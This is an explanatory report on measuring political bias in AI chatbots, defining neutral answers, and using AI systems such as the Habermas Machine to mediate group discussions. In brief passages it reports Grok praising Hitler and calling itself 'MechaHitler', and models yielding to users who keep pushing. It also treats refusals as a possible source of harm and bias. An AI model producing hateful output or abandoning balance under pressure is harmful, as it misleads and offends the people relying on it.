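The main objection is that the Post told every model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Few people ask for answers like that, and 30 words leave little room to present a second side. A critic repeated the test on two of the models and got similar results under the Post's conditions, but the share of left-only answers fell steadily as the critic relaxed those conditions.

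| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions, and only questions that divide the parties | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats chose the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans chose the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, where a model's answer of no matches the view of most Republicans as well as most Democrats.

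The objection is valid for the headline figures. Anyone who read that ChatGPT gives only one side of the argument 80 percent of the time would badly misjudge what its users normally see. The objection is weaker for the comparison between models, because Gemini had the same 30-word limit and nearly always included both sides. What a model leaves out of a short answer also matters in practice. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries above search results, as Gottfried and colleagues found, and those summaries are usually brief.

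A model can also present both sides and still favor one. The critic had two newer AI models score the full-length answers to the questions that divide the parties. They rated 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers as showing at least some preference for the left's arguments, but only 21 percent as failing to give the right's arguments real consideration. Of Claude's answers, 30 percent showed a preference for the left, and all gave the right's arguments real consideration.

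These last figures depend on AI judges, which is a weakness. Hall and his colleagues found that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of human readers. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. Checking whether an argument appears in an answer is easier than rating slant, and on that task the AI judge agreed with the Post's own labels almost every time.

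### Why Grok ranks first, last and in between

Musk promotes Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. Depending on the test, Grok is among the most left-leaning models, the most conservative or the most neutral. The results differ partly because some researchers measure slant without asking readers or counting arguments.

One way to measure a model's political slant is to have it fill in a survey. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) told models to pretend to be an American voter and gave them 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. It then used principal components analysis, which finds the single scale along which people's answers differ most. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 on this scale and strong Democrats about −3. Every model scored below zero, on the Democratic side, though Grok's models were on average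 the most conservative.

A survey records which option a model picks when it must pick one, but Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* argues that people rarely use chatbots this way and that bias is likely to be subtler in long, open-ended answers. The single scale also accounts for only 32 percent of the variation in voters' answers, so two models with the same score may give different answers to many questions.

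Anthropic tested whether models respond equally well to requests from the left and the right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96 percent and GPT-5 scored 89 percent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. A model can pass this test by writing equally good essays for both sides, even if it would favor one when asked for its own view.

Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether five of them stay neutral in election conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Another AI played the user, and a panel of four models judged the results. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, the highest rate of the five.

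| Test | What it captures | Where Grok came |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, first round | Readers' judgments of unnamed answers | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, late summer 2025 | Readers' judgments of unnamed answers | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Survey answers given in the role of a voter | Most conservative, but on the Democratic side |
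| Anthropic | Equal treatment of requests from left and right | Second of six models |
| Washington Post | Arguments included in very short answers | Most right-leaning answers, but more left-leaning ones |
| Vetto | Neutrality through a long conversation | Most neutral of five |

The tests cover several versions of Grok, and xAI has changed its behavior more than once. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted much with politics in Washington. But version changes don't explain all the differences in results. The Post and Vetto both tested Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was by far the more balanced in the Post's test but came last in Vetto's, passing only 30 percent of the time. Since the versions were the same, the tests must account for most of the difference. A model may present both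 sides in its first answer and then give in to a user who keeps pushing.

Grok's slant seems to vary by topic more than its rivals' does, which averages hide. In the Post's test, it gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which is also Musk's position, but leaned left on many other topics. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on that subject, and suggests that Grok otherwise resembles its rivals because it learned from the same data, or even from their answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) used thousands of Americans' judgments of which answers they approved of, and found that Grok was the only model without an overall liberal lean and that it switched sides from issue to issue. A model like this will rank very differently depending on which topics a researcher chooses.

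### From "woke AI" to QuitGPT

Conservatives were complaining about "woke" AI well before most of these studies. In February 2024, they criticized Google's Gemini for drawing Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, apparently because Google had tried too hard to make its images diverse. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. That October, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Anthropic soon published its even-handedness scores. Both companies used their own models as judges. Hall argues that the public is unlikely to accept grades that companies give themselves, even if the grades are right.

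Musk had tried to correct the slant that same July, but after hasty changes, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. A few weeks later, readers who didn't know which model they were judging still rated Grok's answers as the most left-leaning. A company's public image, or even a scandal over its chatbot, can give a wrong impression of what the chatbot usually writes.

The left's complaints have been mainly about money and power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising group. In early 2026, activists cited the donation when they launched QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. By then OpenAI was under attack from both left and right, and readers had rated its answers the most left-leaning of any company's. Boycotters may have had no complaint about those answers. Complaints about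 money and power may partly explain why Democrats' confidence in AI companies fell while the answers still leaned their way.

Other campaign donations have depended more on candidates' views on AI regulation than on their party. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want more safeguards. Voters who learn of these donations can reasonably conclude that AI companies have political interests, but it is harder to say which party those interests favor.

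Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the 2026 midterm elections. In April, 51 percent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose the Republicans, according to Fox News. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33 percent thought both parties were inadequate on AI and 24 percent saw little difference between them. Republicans were no more eager than Democrats to leave companies alone, and in both parties more people saw lightly regulated companies as the bigger risk than feared that strict rules would let China take the lead, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). AI companies have become political, but AI has not become a partisan issue in the way that abortion or gun control is.

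### AI in general, or particular brands?

A county that wants residents of both parties to accept an AI summary would like to know whether they distrust all AI or only some companies' products, because switching suppliers could help only in the second case.

Most polls ask about "AI" or "AI companies" without naming a brand, and many people probably think of ChatGPT when they answer. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults had used it, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 8 percent for Grok and 6 percent for Claude. The general distrust of AI in these polls may therefore partly reflect opinions of OpenAI. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall has the opposite limitation. It isolated the effect of the words by hiding the names, so it can't show how much a reader's trust would change on learning that the words came from Musk's company or from OpenAI.

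An experiment could separate the two by showing everyone the same answer and telling some people it came from Grok and others ChatGPT. *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal more than their trust in scientists in general. If trust in AI works the same way, a company that takes sides will mostly damage its own brand, but its competitors will lose some trust too.

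Democrats and Republicans may also choose different AI systems. On X, users who ask Grok to check posts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. If this pattern spreads, polls could show trust in AI rising in both parties even as Democrats and Republicans become less likely to rely on the same system.

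## What is a politically neutral answer, and can both sides approve of it?

Anyone who wants Democrats and Republicans to rely on the same AI system has to decide how it should answer questions that divide them. Researchers and AI companies have used at least five definitions of a neutral answer. It might have no slant that readers can detect, or come from a model that handles mirror-image requests from the left and the right equally well. It might cover every reasonable view, or be a refusal to discuss the question. Or it might win equal approval from both sides. An answer can easily meet one definition and fail another.

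### Why no answer is neutral in every sense

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that developers can approximate neutrality but never reach it. A moderate answer is also a political position, so a model that recommends a compromise on abortion favors the people who want that compromise. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. No one can fully check whether a system is neutral either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can see the intentions behind it.

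Other reasons are technical. People with opinions write the text that models learn from and rate the models' answers during training. Models also answer partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular person.

The technical obstacles to neutrality limit how closely developers can approach it, and they limit accuracy too. The philosophical objections are more fundamental, but they mostly show that an answer can't be neutral in its content, effects and underlying values all at once. A referee who applies the rules of basketball equally to both teams is neutral in a useful sense, even though the rules favor tall players.

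Fisher and colleagues accept much of this. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the point, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. A system as a whole can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own politics, or come with a published account of its leanings. The eighth approach is a market in which people choose among many systems with different slants.

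Some forms of neutrality would not help opposing camps share a source. A chatbot that mirrors its users' politics treats Democrats and Republicans equally but tells them different things. A market in slanted chatbots could be balanced overall while each customer heard only one side.

### Refusing to answer

A refusal contains no argument for either side, and users can tell at once that the model has declined. But refusals frustrate people and can do harm, for example if a model won't tell members of a minority what their rights are. A model that refuses one party's questions more often than the other's is also biased, even if each refusal looks neutral. An evasive answer causes a subtler problem. If a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and only reports that they now get 30 percent, some readers will take this as an endorsement of 30 percent.

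Refusals also show a weakness in defining neutrality as the absence of slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked readers which party an answer favored. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that a refusal may show no slant and still get much less approval than another answer could.

### The same request from the left and the right

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains the company's test for even-handedness, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposing perspectives, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model then compares the tested model's two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points gets a low score.

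The test also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness but mentioned opposing views in only 46 percent of its answers, the highest share of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and 35 percent. A model can therefore earn a high score for even-handedness by writing two equally good essays that both leave out the other side's arguments.

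Even-handedness scores have changed little since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic later released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, mentioned opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, and refused 4.7 percent of requests. With so many models near the maximum, the score no longer helps much in telling which of them is more neutral.

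Claude and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. The AI judges were more consistent than people, but not necessarily more correct, since two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude was less likely to count this kind of evasion as equal treatment.

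OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies the wording of a question instead of the task. It has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins by saying that the country "is being invaded". An AI judge looks for five faults:

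- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, worse on emotional ones, and worst on strongly charged liberal ones.

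OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often answers to political questions are biased. The test also leaves out answers that draw on web searches, where the choice of sources could introduce bias.

Both companies' tests reward equal treatment, which is appropriate only if the two requests deserve it. If the evidence for one claim is stronger, a model can present equally strong evidence for both only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Neither test measures what Democrats and Republicans think of the answers.

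### Covering every reasonable view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many of the public's views an answer represents. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. An answer's coverage is

coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / viewpoints in the window.

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions on three questions each, from a set of 60, and to vote on what others had written. They identified the viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their views, on a scale from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

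On gun control, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represents only the call for stricter laws, which 61 percent of participants supported, and a mixed position held by 5 percent would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which raises the result to 0.66. With weighting, leaving out a popular view lowers the score more, but small groups get less protection.

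The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score and 0.48 on the weighted one. Their best answers combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints. The scores may be low partly because the test is demanding, since people who hold the same view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted to readers, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. But it is plausible, as they suggest, that a vague centrist answer can seem neutral while representing few people, and that an answer that states several opinions plainly gives readers more to call biased.

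Coverage alone is easy to inflate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs it with validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people hold or regard as defensible. If a model presents all six views on gun control and adds two that nobody holds or would defend, its coverage is perfect but its validity is 6/8, or 75 percent. According to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models represent fewer viewpoints when the prompt reveals what the user believes. Committed partisans may therefore see less variety than tests with neutral questions suggest.

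Someone also has to decide which questions are open and which views are reasonable. Under the definition Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt, an answer qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a false belief could qualify by being popular. The opposite mistake is to treat a settled principle as an open question. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the United Nations' declaration of human rights, it presented several perspectives 69 percent of the time, although the researchers thought it should answer directly. Critics could object that the researchers' choice isn't neutral either.

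### The answer that both sides approve of equally

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a 2026 paper by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, says the purpose of neutrality is to let people on both sides keep trusting the same source. It cites Kydd's work on mediation in support, which is odd, since Kydd's model describes a case where a biased mediator is easier to believe. The paper does acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes succeed. Still, if the aim is a source that both sides will use, it makes sense to ask both whether they approve of its answers.

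People on both sides of a question rate how much they approve of each possible answer, from 0 to 1. The average rating is *s*₁ for one side and *s*₂ for the other. Here are four answers, with invented scores, to the question of whether a town should limit rents.

| Answer | Supporters of rent limits (*s*₁) | Opponents of rent limits (*s*₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for limits | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
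| Discusses both sides but favors limits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The first step is to remove every answer that another one beats, meaning that the other gets at least as much approval from both sides and more from at least one. This removes the refusal, because both sides approve more of each of the other answers. The remaining three form the Pareto frontier, where moving from one answer to another raises one side's approval only by lowering the other's.

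Then choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides. In symbols, if *P* is the frontier, the chosen answer *y*\* is

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*.

In the example, the answer that gives the best case for each side is the point of maximum equal approval. The order of the steps matters, because picking the answer with the smallest gap in approval from all four would lead to the refusal, which both sides dislike equally.

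In theory, only one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides. If two answers each had equal scores from both sides, both sides would prefer the higher-scoring one, so the other couldn't be on the frontier. And because small changes in wording can shift approval slightly, the frontier should run without gaps from answers that one side prefers to answers that the other prefers, passing through a point of equal approval.

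Researchers can test only a few answers, though, and then the answer with the smallest gap in approval can be a poor choice. Suppose the frontier contains only two answers. The two sides' approval scores are 0.60 and 0.62 for the first answer, and 0.80 and 0.61 for the second. The smallest-gap rule picks the first, though it scores 0.20 lower with one side and only 0.01 higher with the other. A rule that maximized the less satisfied side's approval would pick the second. In the study's data, the choice between such rules made little difference.

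A harder problem is that both sides can approve equally of an answer that treats them unequally. If opponents of rent limits distrust AI and mark every answer down by 0.10, the balanced answer in the example scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.56 with opponents. An answer that leans toward the opponents might then have a smaller gap between its two scores. The preferred answer would shift toward the side that is harder to please, whether or not that side had better arguments.

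### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and labor unions. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly for or against a policy. (They had to write one neutral question about school vouchers themselves.) Each question received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of Meta's Llama Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one.

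GPT-5.4 made the balanced answer by shortening the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and adding an opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first and removed formatting so that readers would judge the content.

Each participant stated positions on four issues and read one answer about each issue, without knowing which model had written it. The study defined sides by these positions, not by party, so a Republican who approved of labor unions was on the liberal side of that issue. Most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

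| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the best equal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
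| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

The balanced answer did better with conservatives than any default, and lost little or nothing with liberals. Grok's average scores with the two sides were as close together as the balanced answer's, but both were lower, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. If neutrality were measured only by the gap between the sides, Grok would have rated about as neutral as the balanced answer.

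These scores are average ratings, not the percentage of people who approved. "Neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so 0.68 means that people on average came close to agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. An average of 0.60 indicates acceptance more than enthusiasm, and many people could still have disapproved.

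On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 percent lower than its approval of an answer arguing only for its own position. But conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Since the balanced answers gave both sides equal space, the paper attributes these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

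Fairness ratings were at most 2 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided one. The paper takes this as a sign that balance has little downside. The result is also a little worrying, because people rated an answer arguing only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both.

Answers to questions worded in a politically or emotionally charged way also won significantly less approval than answers to neutrally worded ones. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that its models do worst on charged questions. A system that does well in a calm survey might therefore do worse with angry residents.

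### How far the result extends

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers aimed for 45 percent conservatives, 40 percent liberals and 15 percent moderates, but they had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit enough conservatives. The sample was mostly female, with an average age of 40. People who avoid online surveys may also be warier of AI, and if they are mostly on one political side, the real gap in approval could be wider than the study found.

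Participants judged answers to other people's questions. Each person saw one answer on an issue and couldn't reply, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for months can notice patterns and might tire of hearing the other side each time. Participants who approved of an answer tended to say they would use the AI again, but the study didn't measure whether anyone did. It also hid the models' names, so it can't show how much the brand matters.

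Giving both sides equal weight is open to dispute. If nine people in ten hold one position, the remaining tenth has as much influence over the answer as the majority. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities. Critics of formal equality would answer that treating a powerful group and a weak one identically preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that favoring one would drive the other away.

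They also need a way to exclude fringe views. One option they suggest is to include views based on how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population gets one. An AI company then doesn't have to decide which views are reasonable, but a view is included if it has enough supporters, regardless of the evidence for it.

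### Does equal approval favor the facts?

Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. In the approval study, only 4 percent of the ratings of balanced answers were strongly negative, and about a tenth of those, or roughly one rating in 250, came with a comment about this kind of false balance. The rarity of the complaint is poor evidence that the balance was justified, since readers may not notice when a weak argument gets more space than it deserves.

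The study had little opportunity to find out, because the researchers deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favor a carbon tax, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Answers about a carbon tax still include factual claims, such as how it would affect prices or emissions, but the researchers didn't assess the accuracy of these claims or ask participants to.

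Stray and colleagues argue that equal approval should nevertheless favor factual answers, because people will disapprove of weak arguments for their own position and misleading arguments for the opposing one. To win approval from both sides, an answer would need to make the strongest honest case for each. The researchers also expect well-supported arguments to persuade more people when they appear next to weaker ones. They present both ideas as hypotheses for future research and didn't test either.

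The argument depends on people objecting more to misleading claims than to unwelcome true ones. Suppose there is good evidence that rent limits reduce construction. An answer that mentions it might score 0.60 with supporters of rent limits and 0.70 with opponents. Without it, the answer might score 0.67 and 0.66. Each version scores higher with one side, so both could be on the frontier, and the rule would select the one that omits the evidence. The result would be different if opponents gave the omission a larger penalty, or if supporters minded the evidence less. Researchers could test which reaction is stronger by adding true and false claims to otherwise identical answers and asking both sides to rate them.

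## What happens when AI mediates a political discussion?

In British experiments, an AI mediator helped small groups find statements that most members could endorse and left the groups slightly less divided. But everyone in those experiments had agreed to take part, and a German experiment found that people are less interested in joining a discussion when they learn that AI will help run it. Most of this research sorts people by their views on a single issue, so it is weaker evidence about members of opposing parties.

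### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models from Google DeepMind. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a group never speak to each other. Like a mediator who meets each party to a dispute in a separate room, the system takes in what each person writes privately and proposes a text for all of them. One question takes about 15 minutes:

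1. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes a private opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
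5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favorite.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the favorite. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. Each member chooses between the original favorite and the winning revision.

The voting rule is called the Schulze method. Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system has predicted how they would rank three drafts.

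| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| One | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |

Only one member ranks the local trial first, but the method compares drafts two at a time. Three of the five members prefer the trial to lowering the age everywhere, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so the trial wins. Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

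The Schulze method gives each member equal weight, while maximum equal approval gives each side equal weight. In a group divided four to one, the Schulze method can therefore pick the draft that the four like best.

In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues credit the statements' high endorsement mainly to this simulated election. Errors in the predicted rankings can therefore do a lot of harm. For example, if the model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English, the group statement will suit them less well, even though the rule counts their votes equally.

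### What the groups endorsed

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They taught the mediators how to write a good group statement and promised a bonus for each one the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

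The researchers also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the human-written ones. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages, which seems to refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion. An AI with no visible stake in the question can seem impartial without summarizing people's opinions any more fairly than a human would.

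Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, but perhaps only because they had put effort into their critiques. Another experiment, with 50 groups, tested this by including some revised statements that ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques seems to have improved the statements.

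To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked people before and after the discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They then calculated

group agreement = |percentage who agree − percentage who disagree|.

A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. Scores rose by about eight points on average. If nobody is neutral, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

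Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement. But the mediator may not need to be an AI. Opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, although this comparison was exploratory.

Participants reported no change in their view in 60 percent of rounds, and in 30 percent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. People can evidently endorse a shared text without feeling they have conceded much.

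### Majorities, minorities and steering

A mediator could produce agreement by writing whatever the majority wants. To check for this, the researchers converted every opinion and group statement into a score on a line running from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority. In simplified form,

statement's score = *w* × minority's score + (1 − *w*) × majority's score,

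where *w* is the minority's weight. If the minority's opinions score 0 and the majority's score 1, a statement that scores 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, equal to their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A likely reason is that the first statement appealed to the majority, so people in the minority had more to object to. The measure is rough because the scores of people's written opinions accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed.

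Opinions still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. People in the minority may therefore see more of their argument in the text than their share of the group would justify, and still end up with fewer allies.

It is harder to rule out that an AI mediator steers opinion. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, met for three weekly sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups, though the evidence was weaker for three of those five.

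| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Four of these five shifts are toward positions more common on the left, so a conservative might suspect the AI of influencing them. The researchers tested this by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further toward a position were more likely to move toward it, and found no significant relationship. But this test only compares groups, so it could easily miss a slant that all the groups shared. A second assembly that discussed the same questions without AI would have been a better check.

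### Two sides of an issue are not two parties

Participants knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements when they endorsed them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a system openly. But the researchers told them only that it was an algorithm and gave them no reason to think it favored the other side. By contrast, Republicans in the United States already see a left slant in every major company's models.

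The sides were also unlike opposing parties. Researchers defined the majority and minority separately for each question, so someone in the minority on the voting age could be in the majority on prisons 15 minutes later. Members wrote in private, had few clues to how the others voted, and had no history with one another. No law depended on the result. Of the assembly's nine questions, Brexit was probably the most closely tied to political identity, and opinions on it didn't change.

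In a 2023 American experiment by Argyle and colleagues, AI suggested more even-tempered wording for messages in partisan conversations. Thurgood and colleagues reported in 2026 that one-on-one conversations with an AI can reduce feelings of hostility between parties. Neither experiment tested whether Democrats and Republicans would endorse a shared text that an AI had written for them.

### The critics and the 2026 replies

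The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the Habermas Machine doesn't carry out deliberation at all. Participants sit apart while the system searches for wording they will all accept. The experiments measured agreement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other. Sætra thinks people learn what their opponents value through the friction that the system removes.

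In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between participants. They report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, but this isn't the same as respecting the people who hold them. They also see advantages in keeping participants apart, since people may be more candid with a mediator that won't judge them. They consider it an open empirical question whether a compromise lasts without personal trust. The answer probably depends on the purpose, since neighbors who must share a street for 20 years need more from a meeting than an agreed text.

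They also defend the aim of finding common ground by defining it modestly, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be their deepest beliefs. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next meeting. This is a good answer to the charge that the system hides conflict, provided the drafts do record the disagreements. Selecting drafts by predicted endorsement doesn't favor including a disagreement unless members want to see it there.

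Another criticism is that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a group's opinions rest on a false belief about immigration, the group's statement may repeat it. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. Tessler and colleagues say they deliberately set the problem aside to study how opinions combine. They suggest giving participants an AI expert that draws on balanced, vetted sources, or letting them add notes to each other's claims, as on Community Notes. They warn that either could become a way of "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views. The opposing camps would also need to accept the choice of vetted sources.

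The experiment also can't show that AI is better than a skilled mediator. The human mediators had instructions and a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals, and they never received critiques or revised their drafts. The researchers reply that the system's main attraction is speed and scale. People needed several minutes to write a statement for a small group, while the system needed seconds, and nobody could write one by hand that covered a thousand opinions.

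The system has not been tested at that scale either. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these into one statement for each cluster of ten tables, and then combine the ten cluster statements into one. Residents could read the statements at every level and see at which level their view had dropped out. They acknowledge that maximizing endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements that commit nobody to anything.

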